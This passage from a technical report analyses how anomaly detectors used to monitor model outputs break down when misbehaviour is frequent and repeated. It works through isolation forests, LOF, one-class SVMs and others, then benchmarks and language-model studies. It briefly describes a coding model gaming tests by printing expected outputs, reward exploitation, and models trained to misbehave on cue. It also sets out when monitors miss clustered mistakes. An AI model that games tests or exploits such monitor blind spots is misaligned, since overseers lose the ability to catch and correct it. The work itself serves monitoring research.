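Whether the forest detects an anomaly depends on the anomaly's position as well as on how many anomalies there are. For a single anomaly between two groups of good items, Zheng and colleagues find that the gap needed for detection grows with the square root of the number of good items. The forest can therefore miss a mistake that falls between two common kinds of good answer, even when the mistake is rare. Their exact formula does not extend beyond one feature, and they show that it fails for just four points in two dimensions. With thousands of features, calculations like those above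 are only a guide.

In 2010 Liu, Ting and Zhou published a variant for clusters, SCiForest, in *On Detecting Clustered Anomalies Using SCiForest*. Its splits combine several features, and it chooses the split value by a rule instead of at random. The rule looks for the cut that leaves the two sides as compact as possible, by maximising

(σ − (σ_left + σ_right)/2) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation before the cut and the other two are those of the parts. In the running example at 40%, σ is 3.04. Cutting between the groups leaves parts with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, which gives a gain of 0.80. Slicing off a single extreme output gives only about 0.5. SCiForest should therefore find the boundary with its first cut, where an ordinary tree might cut through the good outputs several times first.

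SCiForest spares the copies the extra split they go through in an ordinary forest, which should help when the misbehaviour rate is just below one half. But it still scores items by path length, which rises with the size of an item's group. If 60% of outputs were misbehaving, SCiForest would therefore separate the two groups cleanly but give the higher anomaly scores to the good outputs.

An isolation forest fitted to a trusted sample avoids these difficulties. An output at 6 lies beyond every trusted item, so it reaches the same leaf as the most extreme of them, after about four splits, whether there is one copy or 600. But the forest gives an output at 6 the same score as one at 600, and the same score as the most extreme trusted item.

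### Nearest-neighbour distance

A simpler approach scores each item by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. A lone anomaly scores high because it has no near neighbours, but a misbehaving output with many copies scores high only if k is larger than the number of copies.

This table gives the distances for an output at the centre of each group, with a typical small k and with a very large one:

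| Anomaly rate | Misbehaving, k = 20 | Good, k = 20 | Misbehaving, k = 450 | Good, k = 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7 | 0.03 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| 40% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 5.7 |

With k = 20, a group of ten copies stands out because each copy has only nine others nearby, so its twentieth neighbour is a good output. With 100 copies, all 20 neighbours are other copies, and the distance only measures how densely the copies are packed. The method therefore fails at the same point as the density detector in the previous section, when more than one output in six misbehaves. Its AUROC is about 0.8 when 10% of outputs misbehave and below 0.1 when 40% do.

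With k = 450, the ranking is nearly perfect even when 40% of the outputs are copies. A copy's 450 nearest neighbours then include all 399 other copies and 51 good outputs, which are far away. At 60% the ranking fails completely, because a copy's 450 nearest neighbours are all in its own cluster, while a good output's include some distant copies.

So k has to be larger than the number of copies and smaller than the number of good outputs, which is possible only if fewer than half the outputs misbehave. Zheng and colleagues' theorem on nearest neighbours similarly requires k to be much larger than the anomalous cluster and much smaller than the normal group. They add that the method therefore depends on a number the user has to pick, whereas the forest's detection threshold depends only on the data. Ting, Tan and Liu (2009), in *Mass*, go further and argue that neither distance nor density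 can rank clustered anomalies accurately. In the running example distance can, but only if the engineer already knows roughly how many copies there are.

Choosing a very large k to be safe has a drawback that doesn't show up in this data set. Real pools contain many kinds of good output, and any kind with fewer than k examples also starts to look anomalous. If 300 users had asked for answers in Welsh, a detector with k = 450 would probably flag all 300 answers.

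### Mahalanobis distance with many features

With one feature, Mahalanobis distance gives the same scores as the calculation in the previous section, which used the mean and standard deviation. If the mean and standard deviation come from a trusted sample instead, the cluster scores 6 at every anomaly rate.

Embeddings have thousands of features, and there the distance has a less obvious problem with repeated outputs. Two facts about a detector fitted to the pool produce it. The first is that the average squared distance over the whole pool always equals the number of features, D. The second is that if identical copies make up a share π of the pool, their squared distance cannot exceed (1 − π)/π, however many features there are and wherever the copies lie. This is the cap from the previous section, squared. The copies therefore look more normal than the average item as soon as

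π > 1/(D + 1).

The tipping point is one half with one feature, 1 in 21 with 20 features, and about 0.02% with the 4,096 features of a typical embedding. With 20 features, then, a mistake that makes up 5% of the pool already scores below average. The pool must contain more items than there are features, or the covariance matrix has no inverse. Near-copies that differ slightly in every feature score somewhat higher than exact copies, but their scores approach the cap as they become more alike.

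Scattered anomalies escape this. Each one deviates in its own direction, so no single direction accumulates enough variance to hide them all.

A robust version of the method fits the mean and covariance to the tightest half of the pool. In the running example, it settles on the good outputs when copies make up 40% of the pool, but on the copies when they make up 60%. *Applications of Signature Methods to Market Anomaly Detection* (2022) reports that this kind of estimate, robust covariance, benefits from more data, while isolation forests work better on smaller samples. More data would not help here, because the proportion of copies would stay the same.

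### Local outlier factor

Plain distance also works poorly as a measure of abnormality when good data vary in density. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) gives an example with a loose cluster of 400 points, a dense cluster of 100, and one stray point just outside the dense cluster. The stray point is nearer to its neighbours than many points in the loose cluster are to theirs, so no distance cutoff can flag it without flagging much of the loose cluster.

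Their solution, the local outlier factor (LOF), compares an item's density with the density around its neighbours. It starts from the item's k-distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, and continues in three steps.

The reachability distance from p to a neighbour o is the ordinary distance d(p, o), unless p is so close that o's own k-distance is larger:

reach(p, o) = max{k-distance(o), d(p, o)}

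This smooths out random variation among items that are very close together. The local reachability density of p is the inverse of its average reachability distance to its k neighbours:

lrd(p) = 1 / mean of reach(p, o)

The LOF is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of p:

LOF(p) = mean of lrd(o) / lrd(p)

Breunig and colleagues prove that items deep inside a cluster have a local outlier factor (LOF) close to 1, whether the cluster is dense or loose. An item scores well above 1 if the area around it is much sparser than the areas around its neighbours.

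In the running example with k = 20 and ten copies, each copy's neighbours are the nine other copies and 11 good outputs. Those good outputs have far closer neighbours than the copies do, so the copies have an LOF of about 5, compared with about 3 for the most extreme good outputs. With 100, 400 or 600 copies, every neighbour of a typical copy is another copy with much the same density, so its LOF is about 1, as it is for good outputs.

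At 40%, plain distance with k = 20 ranks good outputs as more suspicious than bad ones, while LOF barely distinguishes the two. An operator without labels would notice neither failure, but the reversed ranking does more damage because reviewers would spend their time on good outputs and let the misbehaving ones through.

Breunig and colleagues knew that k determines which groups can stand out. They describe the upper end of the range for k as the largest number of nearby items that could all count as outliers. In one of their data sets, with groups of 10, 35 and 500, members of the smallest group are strong outliers for k between 10 and 35. Members of the group of 35 become outliers only from k = 45, when their neighbourhoods start to reach the group of 500. They recommend computing the LOF over a range of k and keeping each item's highest score, and they say that starting the range somewhere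 from 10 to 20 usually works well.

Raising k helps LOF less than it helps plain distance. With 400 copies and k = 450, 399 of a copy's neighbours are other copies, and each contributes a ratio of about 1 to the average. The other 51 neighbours are good outputs, which contribute about 2.5 each. The copy's LOF is therefore only 1.2, which is lower than the scores of good outputs in the tails.

Exact duplicates need separate treatment. If an item has at least k identical copies, its average reachability distance is zero and its density is infinite. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions. An engineer could also delete duplicates before fitting, so that 400 word-for-word copies become one isolated item that any of these detectors would find easily. Deleting duplicates wouldn't help if the model reworded its mistake each time.

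### One-class support vector machine

One-class methods draw a boundary around most of the data and flag whatever falls outside it. The classic example is the one-class support vector machine (SVM), which Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues described in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (2001).

The method first maps each item x to a point Φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions, using a similarity function called a kernel. It then looks for a flat surface that separates most of the mapped items from the origin by as wide a margin as possible. Formally, it minimises

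½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for each of the n training items. The vector w and the offset ρ define the surface, and ξᵢ measures how far item i falls on the wrong side of it. Back in the original space, the flat surface becomes a curved boundary, which may enclose several separate regions.

The engineer sets ν, a number between 0 and 1. Schölkopf and colleagues proved that at most a fraction ν of the training items can fall outside the boundary. The solution gives each of the n training items a weight between 0 and 1/(νn), and the weights sum to 1. Every item outside the boundary gets the maximum weight, so at most νn items can fall outside it.

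With a trusted sample, this guarantee is useful because it limits false alarms on the training data. With a mixed pool, it also limits how many misbehaving outputs the method can catch. At ν = 0.05, at most 50 of 1,000 items fall outside the boundary, so if 100 of the 1,000 misbehave, the method accepts at least 50 of those as normal.

The real result is likely to be much worse than this limit, because nothing makes the 50 excluded items misbehaving ones. With a narrow kernel and plenty of data, the boundary approaches the one that encloses the densest part of the pool. The table shows which outputs an ideal boundary of this kind would exclude:

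| Anomaly rate | Misbehaving outputs in the pool | Misbehaving outputs excluded | Good outputs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 41 |
| 40% | 400 | 7 | 43 |
| 60% | 600 | 6 | 44 |

The detector catches fewer misbehaving outputs as misbehaviour becomes more common. When 10% of outputs are misbehaving, the spike they form is dense enough to lie mostly inside the boundary, and the outputs left outside come largely from the tails of the good group.

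Setting ν to 0.4 to match a known misbehaviour rate of 40% would make things worse. The ideal boundary would then exclude about 360 of the 600 good outputs and only 40 of the 400 misbehaving ones, because the spike is the densest region and so the last to be excluded.

### Deep SVDD

The one-class SVM takes its features and kernel as given. In *Deep One-Class Classification* (2018), Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues introduced Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which trains a neural network to produce suitable features. The network f maps every training item to a point, and training pulls these points towards a fixed centre c by minimising

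(1/n) Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − c‖²

plus a small penalty on large weights. The anomaly score of a new item is its squared distance from c. The authors set c to the average output of the untrained network. They also remove the network's bias terms, because a network with biases could reduce the loss to zero by mapping every possible input to c.

The method relies on the network learning to bring only normal items close to the centre. In a mixed pool, the loss weights every item equally, so common anomalies strongly influence what the network learns. Suppose the untrained network passes on the single feature of the running example unchanged, so that the centre c is the mean of the pool. The copies then account for about a quarter of the initial loss at an anomaly rate of 1% and about 70% at 10%, because the loss squares their large distance from the centre. The quickest way to reduce the loss is to move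 the copies closer to the centre.

Deep SVDD can pull anomalies towards the centre more easily when they form a tight cluster. Near-copies have almost the same features, so one adjustment to the weights moves them all. Scattered anomalies each need a separate adjustment, and these may conflict with one another or with the good data. How far the near-copies move depends on how flexible the network is and how long it trains, so there is no fixed anomaly rate at which Deep SVDD fails.

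The paper also includes a soft-boundary version, which learns a sphere around c and allows some items to fall outside it. As in the one-class SVM, the share outside can be at most ν, so at ν = 0.05 this version must also accept at least half of 100 anomalies.

### What breaks each method

The table shows the effect of having more anomalies separately from the effect of the anomalies being more alike. The AUROC figures are estimates for the running example at anomaly rates of 10%, 40% and 60%.

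| Method | As anomalies multiply | As they cluster more tightly | AUROC at 10%, 40%, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Paths lengthen until the groups tie, just below 40% | Almost no effect once the cluster is separate, but scattered anomalies are much easier to find | 0.95, 0.5, 0.1 |
| SCiForest | Separates the groups cleanly, but the smaller one still scores higher | Easier to cut off from the good outputs | not estimated |
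| Neighbour distance, k = 20 | Fails once there are more than about 20 copies | Reverses sooner: above 17% here, but only above 50% if the cluster were as wide as the good group | 0.8, 0.1, below 0.1 |
| Neighbour distance, k = 450 | Works until there are about 450 copies | Little effect | 1.0, 1.0, 0.0 |
| Local outlier factor, k = 20 | Scores fall to about 1 once there are more than about 20 copies | Little effect, because copies are compared with copies | slightly above 0.5, then about 0.5 |
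| Mahalanobis distance | The cluster shifts the mean and inflates the variance | With many features, copies look normal at very low rates | 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 |
| One-class SVM (ideal boundary) | At most a share ν of the pool can fall outside | The cluster becomes the densest region and the last to be excluded | 0.8, 0.1, below 0.1 |
| Deep SVDD | Anomalies dominate the training loss | One adjustment moves all the copies to the centre | depends on training |

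## Benchmark results as the share of anomalies rises

The breakdown rates calculated so far come from an artificial data set with one feature. Real data have many features and messier anomalies. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 detection algorithms, including those discussed above, on 57 data sets, which included medical, financial and network-security records. Ten of the data sets were new and consisted of images and texts converted into embeddings. Fourteen of the algorithms were unsupervised, and the others learned from labels for some or all of the anomalies.

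Han and colleagues fitted each detector to 70% of a data set, anomalies included, and tested it on the remaining 30%. Both parts had the same anomaly rate, so the results show how well unsupervised detectors work when fitted to a mix of normal and anomalous examples. They kept only data sets with an anomaly rate below 40%, and set the rate in their ten new data sets to 5%.

None of the unsupervised methods was significantly better than the rest overall, and Deep SVDD did worse than many simpler ones. Most of the algorithms designed to use a few labels beat the best unsupervised method when given labels for just 1% of the training anomalies.

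The type of anomaly also mattered. Han and colleagues replaced the anomalies in real data sets with artificial ones of a known type. The local outlier factor did best when anomalies deviated only from their immediate surroundings, and nearest-neighbour distance did best when anomalies were scattered over the whole range of the data. The local outlier factor did poorly on clustered anomalies, for which the one-class SVM was the best unsupervised method.

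That last result seems to conflict with the running example, where the one-class SVM accepts almost all the near-copies once they make up 10% of the pool. The results probably differ because near-copies of one mistake are packed much more tightly than the clusters in ADBench. ADBench creates a cluster by moving the centre of the normal data without reducing its spread, so a cluster with fewer items than the normal group is also less dense.

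Clustered anomalies were also the only type for which methods given a few labels beat the best unsupervised method. Han and colleagues explain that clustered anomalies behave alike, so a few labelled examples can represent the others. This is encouraging for monitoring a model that repeats its mistakes, because a reviewer who finds a few copies of a mistake can recognise the rest.

### Six copies of every anomaly

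One ADBench experiment is directly relevant to repeated misbehaviour. After splitting each data set, Han and colleagues duplicated the anomalies up to six times in both the training and test parts. With six-fold duplication, the AUROC of the unsupervised methods fell by a median of 16.4%, enough to lower a detector's score from 0.80 to roughly 0.65. The median change was −0.05% for methods that used some labels and +0.13% for fully supervised ones.

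This fall must have come from the data used for fitting, because copies in the test data don't change AUROC if every anomaly has the same number of them.

If each anomaly ends up with six copies in total, an anomaly rate of π becomes

6π / (1 + 5π).

An anomaly rate of 1% rises to about 6%, 5% to 24%, 10% to 40% and 20% to 60%. Anomalies would then have made up most of the pool on a few data sets. The 16.4% is a median over data sets that started at very different rates, so it does not show how harmful a given rate is. Han and colleagues list tests at different natural anomaly rates as future work.

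The ADBench figure also probably understates the problem for a model that repeats a mistake hundreds of times. When there are only six copies of an anomaly, a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 20 can still find them if no other anomalies lie nearby.

### What later benchmarks changed

*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that researchers often propose highly complex detectors, but later comparisons find two older methods, nearest-neighbour distance and isolation forests, still competitive.

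Some of ADBench's own scores need correcting. According to *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026), the official code enlarges every data set of fewer than 1,000 items to exactly 1,000 by sampling items at random with replacement. It does this before splitting the data, so copies of one item can land in both the training and test sets. This affects 12 of the 47 older data sets, where an average of 88.5% of test items have an identical copy in the training data when the training set is mixed.

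When the training data are all normal, test items that duplicate training items make a detector look better than it is. A normal test item with a duplicate is at distance zero from the training data and gets a very low anomaly score, while anomalies have no duplicates there and keep their high scores. When the training data also contain anomalies, anomalous test items have duplicates too, so the bias could go either way.

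The resampling also repeats anomalies before anyone deliberately duplicates them. WDBC, one of the smallest data sets, has 367 items, including about ten anomalies. The enlarged version has about 27 anomalies, all copies of those ten. The 2026 paper therefore uses each data set at its original size, so its results on the 12 data sets, and any averages that include them, are not comparable with scores from the official code.

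### Contamination curves

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of contamination more directly in *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection*. They varied only the share of anomalies in the training data, and tested their own method and eight competing methods.

Deep Isolation Forest passes the data through 50 untrained neural networks with random weights. Each network produces a new set of features, and the method grows six isolation trees on each set. A straight cut through the new features corresponds to a curved cut through the original ones, so the trees can isolate anomalies that straight cuts through the original features would miss, such as a group surrounded by a ring of normal items. On ten tabular data sets with natural anomaly rates between 0.2% and 9.5%, its average AUROC was 0.925, compared with 0.836 for the ordinary isolation forest.

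To test the effect of contamination, the researchers added or removed anomalies to vary their share of the training data from 0% to 10%, then tested every detector on the original data. Nearly all the detectors got worse as contamination rose. Deep Isolation Forest held up best on most data sets. Ensembles of trained neural networks generally withstood contamination better than the other forests, but several did badly on particular data sets.

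One detector, an ensemble of REPEN, improved on one data set as contamination rose. REPEN uses a simpler detector to pick out likely anomalies and then trains on them as examples. Xu and colleagues suggest that the simpler detector worked well on those data, so more contamination gave REPEN more correct examples to learn from.

These curves stop at 10%, far below the rate of nearly 40% at which the ordinary isolation forest's ranking breaks down in the running example. Deep Isolation Forest might break down at a similar rate, because it still relies on how many cuts it takes to isolate an item, and new features do not change how many copies of an item there are.

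Kim, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, went further. Their Satellite data set contains 31.6% anomalies, and they made less contaminated versions by removing some. They tested Deep SVDD, a normalising flow (a neural network that estimates density) and an autoencoder, which compresses each item and scores it by how badly it reconstructs the original. These are the AUROCs at the two ends of the range:

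| Detector | 0.1% anomalies | 31.6% anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.859 | 0.682 |
| Normalising flow | 0.953 | 0.723 |
| Autoencoder | 0.821 | 0.620 |

All three lost around 0.2. The exact losses are uncertain because the 0.1% version has only about four anomalies and its results varied a lot between runs. The detectors still ranked anomalies better than chance when anomalies made up almost a third of the data. Nearest-neighbour distance with k = 20 fails to do this in the running example.

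### The declared rate and the real rate

When setting up a detector, a user may declare the wrong contamination (the expected share of anomalies), which has different effects from having more anomalies in the data.

Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, tested an isolation forest, a local outlier factor detector and a one-class SVM on six data sets covering network attacks, card fraud and heart recordings. They gave each detector incorrect values for the share of anomalies in the data. They expected accuracy to be highest at the true share and lower on either side of it. This was roughly the pattern for all three detectors on the card-fraud data, and for the isolation forest on one of the network data sets. In most other cases an incorrect value did little harm, and sometimes it improved accuracy.

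Much of this robustness, which Masakuna and colleagues call unexpected, follows from how the detectors use the declared rate. In the usual implementations of the isolation forest and the local outlier factor, the rate only moves the threshold, so the scores and ranking stay the same. In the one-class SVM, the corresponding setting, ν, does change the boundary.

The test sets may also explain why declaring the wrong anomaly rate sometimes helped. They held about as many anomalies as normal items, so raising recall by one point counted as much as lowering the false-alarm rate by one point. Suppose that 5% of the training data are anomalies, and that a detector catches half of them when the user declares 5% and 80% when the user declares 15%. The false-alarm rate would rise from 2.6% to 11.6%, but accuracy on a balanced test set would rise from 74% to 84%. On a stream of outputs with few anomalies,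 the same change would mostly add false alarms.

The study therefore offers some reassurance to an engineer who guesses an anomaly rate of 10% when the true rate is 5%. It does not show that a detector still works when the true rate rises from 5% to 40%, a change that can alter the ranking itself.

Knowing the true anomaly rate also doesn't guarantee a better ranking. When Kim and colleagues gave this rate to the soft-boundary version of Deep SVDD, it did worse than plain Deep SVDD, which doesn't use the rate, on six of seven data sets. On Satellite, its AUROC was 0.624, compared with 0.682 for the plain version.

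### Text

Most of the data sets above contain numbers or images, and there is less evidence on text. Xiao and Fan compared detectors on embeddings of news, social media posts and scientific publications, made with both older language models and large ones. On the embeddings from large models, deep detectors did no better than simple ones such as nearest-neighbour distance and the isolation forest.

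They also found that a few underlying patterns accounted for most of the variation in scores across embeddings and data sets. An engineer choosing an embedding can therefore test a few combinations and predict the rest fairly well. However, they compared embeddings, pooling methods and detectors rather than anomaly rates.

*DATE* (Manolache, Brad and Burceanu, 2021) is an older experiment that included contaminated text. It trained a neural network on news articles and on posts from online discussion groups, treating one topic as normal and all others as anomalous. Training did not require labels. A program replaced some words in each text with plausible alternatives, and the network learned to identify which words were original and which of a fixed set of replacement patterns the program had used. At test time, the network receives an unaltered text. If the text is unlike the training data,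 the network assigns a lower probability to its words being original, which raises the anomaly score.

When trained on clean data, DATE beat the previous best methods by 13.5 percentage points of AUROC on the discussion posts and 6.9 on the news articles. It still beat them when off-topic texts made up 10% of its training data and the other methods were trained on clean data.

Manolache and colleagues justify this kind of training by inlier priority, meaning that the network learns normal items first because they produce larger corrections to its weights than anomalies do. Off-topic texts from several subjects are varied enough for this to work when they make up 10% of the data. A repeated mistake is harder to catch, because the network would probably learn hundreds of near-copies early too.

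### When overlap reverses the ranking

A ranking can also reverse when the training data contain no anomalies. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) studied a common way to build benchmarks from labelled images. The researcher picks one of ten classes, such as a type of animal or clothing, to be the anomaly, fits a detector to the other nine, and repeats this for each class.

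The experiments used three image collections and three detectors: nearest-neighbour distance, isolation forest and the local outlier factor. For each collection, the detectors were fitted to raw pixels and, separately, to features from a neural network trained on the normal classes. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was below 0.5 for 43% of class-detector combinations using pixels and 50% using the learned features.

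This happens because the held-out class overlaps with the normal ones. The nine normal classes together cover a wide range, so images of the tenth often fall in the middle, while unusual images of the normal classes lie at the edges. Reversing the scores would not fix this, because the ranking is in the right direction for some held-out classes and reversed for others. An operator who does not know what kind of anomaly to expect cannot know which case applies.

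Ascárate and colleagues propose a diagnostic that requires no training, called neighbourhood class leakage. For each of m labelled items, it finds the k nearest neighbours and counts the share with a different label:

leakage = (1/m) Σᵢ (neighbours of item i with a different label) / k

A leakage near zero means that items mostly sit among their own kind. With ten equal classes mixed completely at random, it would be about 0.9. This table shows the leakage and how often the ranking was reversed, averaged over the three detectors:

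| Images | Features | Leakage | Share of reversed rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | pixels | 0.24 | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | learned | 0.23 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | pixels | 0.76 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | learned | 0.79 | 50% |
| Imagenette | pixels | 0.78 | 43% |
| Imagenette | learned | 0.84 | 50% |

The two Fashion-MNIST rows have almost the same leakage but quite different reversal rates, so the diagnostic is only a rough guide. Six rows from three image collections are also little evidence for a general rule, and the study didn't include text. The same problem could easily arise with text, though, because a trusted sample of good answers on many subjects covers a wide range, and a misbehaving answer on a routine subject could fall in the middle of it.

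An operator could run the diagnostic on a small labelled set of good and misbehaving outputs before relying on a trusted sample. The diagnostic would not detect the reversal that contamination causes. When 40% of the outputs in the running example are near-copies, nearly every output's 20 nearest neighbours are of its own kind, so leakage is close to zero. But nearest-neighbour distance fitted to that pool has an AUROC of about 0.1.

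### Latent Outlier Exposure

Some training methods try to allow for contamination. The simplest removes the most suspicious items from the training data and refits the detector. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) object in *Calibrated One-class Classification for Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection* that contamination can bias this filter too, and that it may remove unusual but normal items that the detector needs to learn the boundary between normal and anomalous.

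Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, keep the suspects and learn from them. Their method uses two losses, or measures of error. One is low for items that look normal and the other is low for items that look anomalous. With Deep SVDD, where f(x) is the network's output for item x and c is the centre, the two are

normal loss = ‖f(x) − c‖² and anomaly loss = 1/‖f(x) − c‖².

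Reducing the first pulls an item towards the centre, and reducing the second pushes it away. Training alternates between guessing labels and adjusting the network:

1. For each item in a batch, subtract the anomaly loss from the normal loss.
2. Label the items with the largest differences as anomalies, up to a share α that the engineer has chosen in advance, and label the rest as normal.
3. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce the normal loss on the normal items and the anomaly loss on the anomalies.
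4. Repeat with the next batch.

A "soft" version applies both losses equally to each suspected anomaly, since the guess may be wrong. After training, the detector scores new items using only the normal loss, because future anomalies may differ from those in the training data.

Latent Outlier Exposure produced large gains at 10% contamination. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it raised AUROC from 0.913, for a detector that treated all its training data as normal, to 0.949. The same detector trained on clean data reached 0.957. On 28 of 30 tabular data sets, the soft version of the method had a higher F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) than ordinary training with one of the two detectors tested. On thyroid disease records, F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.82.

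The tabular tests may have been easier than real contamination. To avoid reusing test items in training, Qiu and colleagues made the training anomalies by adding random noise to the test anomalies. The noise had the same variance as the test anomalies, so the training anomalies had twice the variance and were less tightly clustered.

Their most contaminated data came from surveillance videos of a walkway, in which the detector had to find unusual frames. The table gives the AUROC at three levels of contamination:

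| Training method | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everything as normal | 0.852 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Remove suspects | 0.827 | 0.749 | 0.693 |
| Latent Outlier Exposure, hard labels | 0.823 | 0.596 | 0.568 |
| Latent Outlier Exposure, soft labels | 0.868 | 0.792 | 0.715 |

The soft version was better than ordinary training at all three levels, but its AUROC fell by 0.15 as the share of anomalies rose from 10% to 30%. The hard version was worse than ordinary training at every level, and at 30% it was close to chance. Qiu and colleagues warn that hard labels can be overconfident. If the method labels a normal frame as an anomaly, it trains the network to push similar frames away from the normal ones. At 30%, an older method that also trains on its own predictions scored 0.717, about the same as the soft version.

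The method needs an assumed anomaly rate, α, and the researchers tested combinations of true and assumed rates on CIFAR-10. When the assumed rate was off by five percentage points, the hard version lost at most 1.4 points of AUROC, and both versions always beat ordinary training. The soft version also beat removing suspected anomalies when the assumed rate was off by as much as 15 points.

A larger error could matter more. If the engineer in the running example assumed 10% misbehaviour when the true share was 40%, and the first scores were distances from the pool's mean, the method would label 100 outputs as anomalies. Only about half of those would be misbehaving, and nearly 350 misbehaving near-copies would stay in the training data, treated as normal.

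Even setting α to the correct rate doesn't ensure a good start. If 60% of the outputs misbehave and the engineer sets α to 60%, about 350 of the 400 good outputs would start with the label "anomaly", because they lie further from the mean than the near-copies do. Qiu and colleagues show that the alternating steps converge to a local optimum, meaning a solution that small changes cannot improve, but this isn't guaranteed to be the right solution.

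### Iterative reweighting

Kim and colleagues avoid both hard labels and an assumed rate. They train a detector on all the data, score every item, give each one a weight according to its score, and train again. The weight of an item with anomaly score s is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(a(s − median score))),

where a depends on the spread of the scores and sets how sharply the weight falls. An item with the median score gets a weight of one half. Items with lower scores count for more in the next round, and items with higher scores count for less.

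On the Satellite data, with 31.6% anomalies, reweighting raised Deep SVDD's AUROC from 0.682 to 0.807 and the autoencoder's from 0.620 to 0.702. The normalising flow gained much less, from 0.723 to 0.743. The gains on two image collections were also small. With 20% contamination, the largest was from 0.684 to 0.706.

Performance rose and fell between rounds, so the result depended on when training stopped. The researchers could not use AUROC to choose the best round, since that requires labels. They picked the round in which the fewest items had moved from one half of the ranking to the other since the previous round. On average, this rule captured 58.7% of the improvement that the best round would have given. On one data set, the autoencoder ended up slightly worse than it was without reweighting.

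Using the median reintroduces a form of the assumption that anomalies are in the minority. About half the items get a weight above one half, whatever the true anomaly rate. With 10% anomalies, many normal items lose influence, which wastes data but may do little harm. With 60% anomalies, at least a sixth of the anomalies must fall in the higher-weighted half, because the other half can hold only 50% of the items.

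The result could be far worse if the first ranking is reversed. Suppose again that the first scores are distances from the mean and that 60% of outputs misbehave. The favoured half would contain about 440 near-copies of the same mistake and only 60 good outputs. Kim and colleagues believe that their method reinforces its earlier ranking, because items with low weights have less influence on training and so get higher anomaly scores in the next round. That helps when the first ranking is mostly right, but here it would train the detector to score the repeated mistake as normal.

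### How much evidence reaches 30% to 60%

Few of these experiments tested contamination as high as 30%:

| Experiment | Anomalies in the training data | Highest contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, original data sets | Mostly natural, of mixed types | Just under 40% |
| Han and colleagues, duplicated anomalies | Up to six copies of each | Above 50% on some data sets, but reported as a median over all |
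| Xu and colleagues, Deep Isolation Forest | Anomalies added to or removed from tabular data | 10% |
| Manolache and colleagues | Texts on other topics | 10% in the main result |
| Ascárate and colleagues | None | 0% |
| Qiu and colleagues, tabular data | Test anomalies with added noise | 10% on 30 data sets, 20% on two |
| Qiu and colleagues, images | Other classes of image, or noisy defects | 20% |
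| Qiu and colleagues, video | Unusual frames | 30% |
| Kim and colleagues, tabular data | Natural | 31.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, images | Other classes of image | 20% |

The two experiments that varied contamination up to 30% each used a single data set, one of satellite measurements and the other of video. SpamBase, a set of emails in the ADBench collection, has 39.9% anomalies, but that share is fixed, so it can't show how results change as the share rises. None of the experiments shows how a detector's ranking changes as anomalies go from a minority of the pool to a majority.

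These studies also provide little evidence about repeated anomalies. Except in the duplication test, the contaminating anomalies were mostly different items, such as texts on several topics or images from nine classes. None of the studies tested a pool in which 40% of outputs are rewordings of one mistake, which is a harder case for the isolation, density and one-class detectors in the running example. Blanchard and colleagues tested pools with up to 50% anomalies, but their method also used a trusted sample.

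## Language-model experiments with a trusted sample of good behaviour

A detector fitted to a trusted sample keeps the same definition of normal however often the model misbehaves. Most experiments that use this approach with language models belong to a field called mechanistic anomaly detection. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022, asking whether a model had produced an output through its usual internal process. For example, a coding model might usually pass a test by solving the problem, but occasionally by recognising the test and printing the expected result. The test report looks the same either way, but the computations inside the model differ. An engineer can look for that difference without knowing what form the cheating will take.

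*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced Polynomaly, an early benchmark for detecting misbehaviour by comparison with a trusted reference. It uses reinforcement-learning policies (rules for choosing actions, learned by trial and error) rather than language models. The detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one, and must decide whether the unknown policy has learned to exploit a flaw in its reward. The simplest detectors measure how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are. Frequent misbehaviour should make their task easier, since they judge a whole policy rather than a single action.

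### Quirky models

Johnston and colleagues worked with "quirky" models, which researchers train to misbehave on cue. They fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that mention a character, such as whether Alice thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The models learn to answer correctly when the character is Alice and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it is Bob. Bob's answers are the anomalies, even though some of them are correct.

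In the first version of these data, every normal question named Alice and every anomalous one named Bob, so a detector could succeed by reacting to an unfamiliar name. EleutherAI, the research group that made the models, reports an average AUROC of 0.95 on that version. Johnston and colleagues instead used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. Their trusted sample contains only Alice-like questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names. The test pool contains both kinds of question from the hardest quarter, with 12 other names of each kind, so a detector gains nothing by reacting to new names or harder questions. They say anomalies are not rare in the pool but do not give the share.

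Some detectors used only the trusted sample. They scored each test item by its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted data or by its local outlier factor. The researchers applied these scores to several kinds of feature. The simplest were the model's activations, and others were estimates of how much disabling each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) would change the answer.

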